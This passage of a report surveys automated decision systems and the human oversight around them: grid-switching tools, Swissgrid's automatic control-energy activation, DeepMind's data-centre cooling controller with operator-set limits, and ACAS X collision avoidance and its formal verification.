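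Other projects are at a similar stage. AINETUS, also on the LF Energy programme, combines learned agents with explanations and estimates of uncertainty, and uses Grid2Op for training and validation. The German project *InnOpTEM* is developing four ways of adding switching to congestion management, one of which uses several learning agents. So far they are intended mainly as decision support. In Austria, FFG's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) powered grid operation decision support system* (2026) lists a two-year project to build a learned advisory tool for planning and congestion management. Switching can also be improved without learning. Westerbeck and Mitri (2026), of the German operator 50Hertz and the French operator RTE, combine two conventional optimisers into a tool fast enough for real-time use.

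NESO's wider survey found that 13 grid operators were using partly developed switching tools, but only in tests or for limited control-room support. Only a few operators had begun to introduce machine learning, and NESO expects people to remain in the loop.

Grid operators have automated other decisions more fully. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner describes a tool at the Swiss operator Swissgrid that calculates how much control energy is needed to keep supply and demand in balance. It then selects the cheapest offers from the market and activates them without human approval. Operators regularly review the results.

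At first, the tool only suggested actions, which operators had to carry out themselves. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. The company introduced the automatic version between January and May 2025. Requiring approval for every action evidently has its own drawbacks, at least for frequent and routine decisions. Steiner, who writes for the company, gives no figure for the savings and does not specify whether the tool uses reinforcement learning.

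| System | How it chooses actions | Status | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jendrian's agents | Learned policy with an action mask | Simulation and demonstration | Intended as decision support |
| AINETUS | Learned agents | Open-source development | Intended as decision support |
| GridOptions | Optimised plans on a fixed shortlist | Early version in use at TenneT | Yes |
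| MISO's operating guides | Proposals that passed two reviews | In use | Yes, and operators carry out the switching |
| Swissgrid's tool | AI of an unspecified kind | In use since 2025 | No |

None of this work puts a learned controller in charge of switching on a live transmission grid.

### Cooling plants with limits set by operators

Learned controllers have had more freedom in cooling large buildings, where a mistake is usually easier to reverse than a blackout. Google's AI company DeepMind began with a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators vetted and applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applies the settings itself.

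Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. Operators could not vet the billions of possible combinations one by one, so they set limits that every combination must respect. The controller discards combinations that break these limits or whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then sends the best remaining one to the data centre. There, the local control system checks it against its own limits. If anything goes wrong, or an operator chooses to leave AI control, the plant returns to its conventional rules.

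Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, compared with the plant's performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they deliberately kept the controller within a narrower range than necessary, giving up some savings for safety, but they do not estimate how much. The restricted controller's 30% savings were measured against the older methods, so the figure does not show how much wider limits would have added.

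*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the approach at two commercial sites, where the learned controller used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls. The method can therefore work outside Google's own buildings, and other companies were willing to try it. Measuring how much the limits reduce these savings would require a further experiment in which the same controller ran with narrow limits on some days and wider ones on others. Cooling plants would suit such a test because operators could widen one limit at a time and return to the existing controls if necessary.

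The fallback is the hardest part of this approach to transfer to a power grid. A cooling plant that reverts to its old rules uses more electricity but still keeps the building cool, whereas a grid controller that falls back to "do nothing" may fail to protect an overloaded line.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft, is much closer to a fixed action library. The version for large airliners chooses from a short list of vertical advisories, such as "do not climb", "descend" or "climb faster", or issues none. Pilots train for each advisory and are expected to respond within seconds.

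Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the design in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with a very large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for alerting the pilot or changing the advice. A computer then calculates the expected penalty for each advisory in every state. These values are similar to $Q$-values, but they are calculated from a model instead of learned. In flight, the system looks them up about once a second, allowing for sensor errors, and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. Additional rules that depend on the situation act like a mask, for example by preventing advice that would send both aircraft the same way.

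In simulated encounters, the new logic led to fewer near collisions than TCAS, the system airliners already carried, and gave fewer alerts. The list of advisories is short enough for outsiders to examine mathematically. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) proved under which conditions each type of advice is safe, given certain assumptions about how the aircraft move. It then compared these conditions with a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the proof. The errors lay in when the system chose an advisory, since every advisory on the list was familiar and sensible in itself.

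The comparison with TCAS does not measure how much performance is lost by using the short list of actions, because TCAS also gives only vertical advice. Neither system can tell a pilot to turn, so both are at the same disadvantage in encounters where a turn would have been the better escape.
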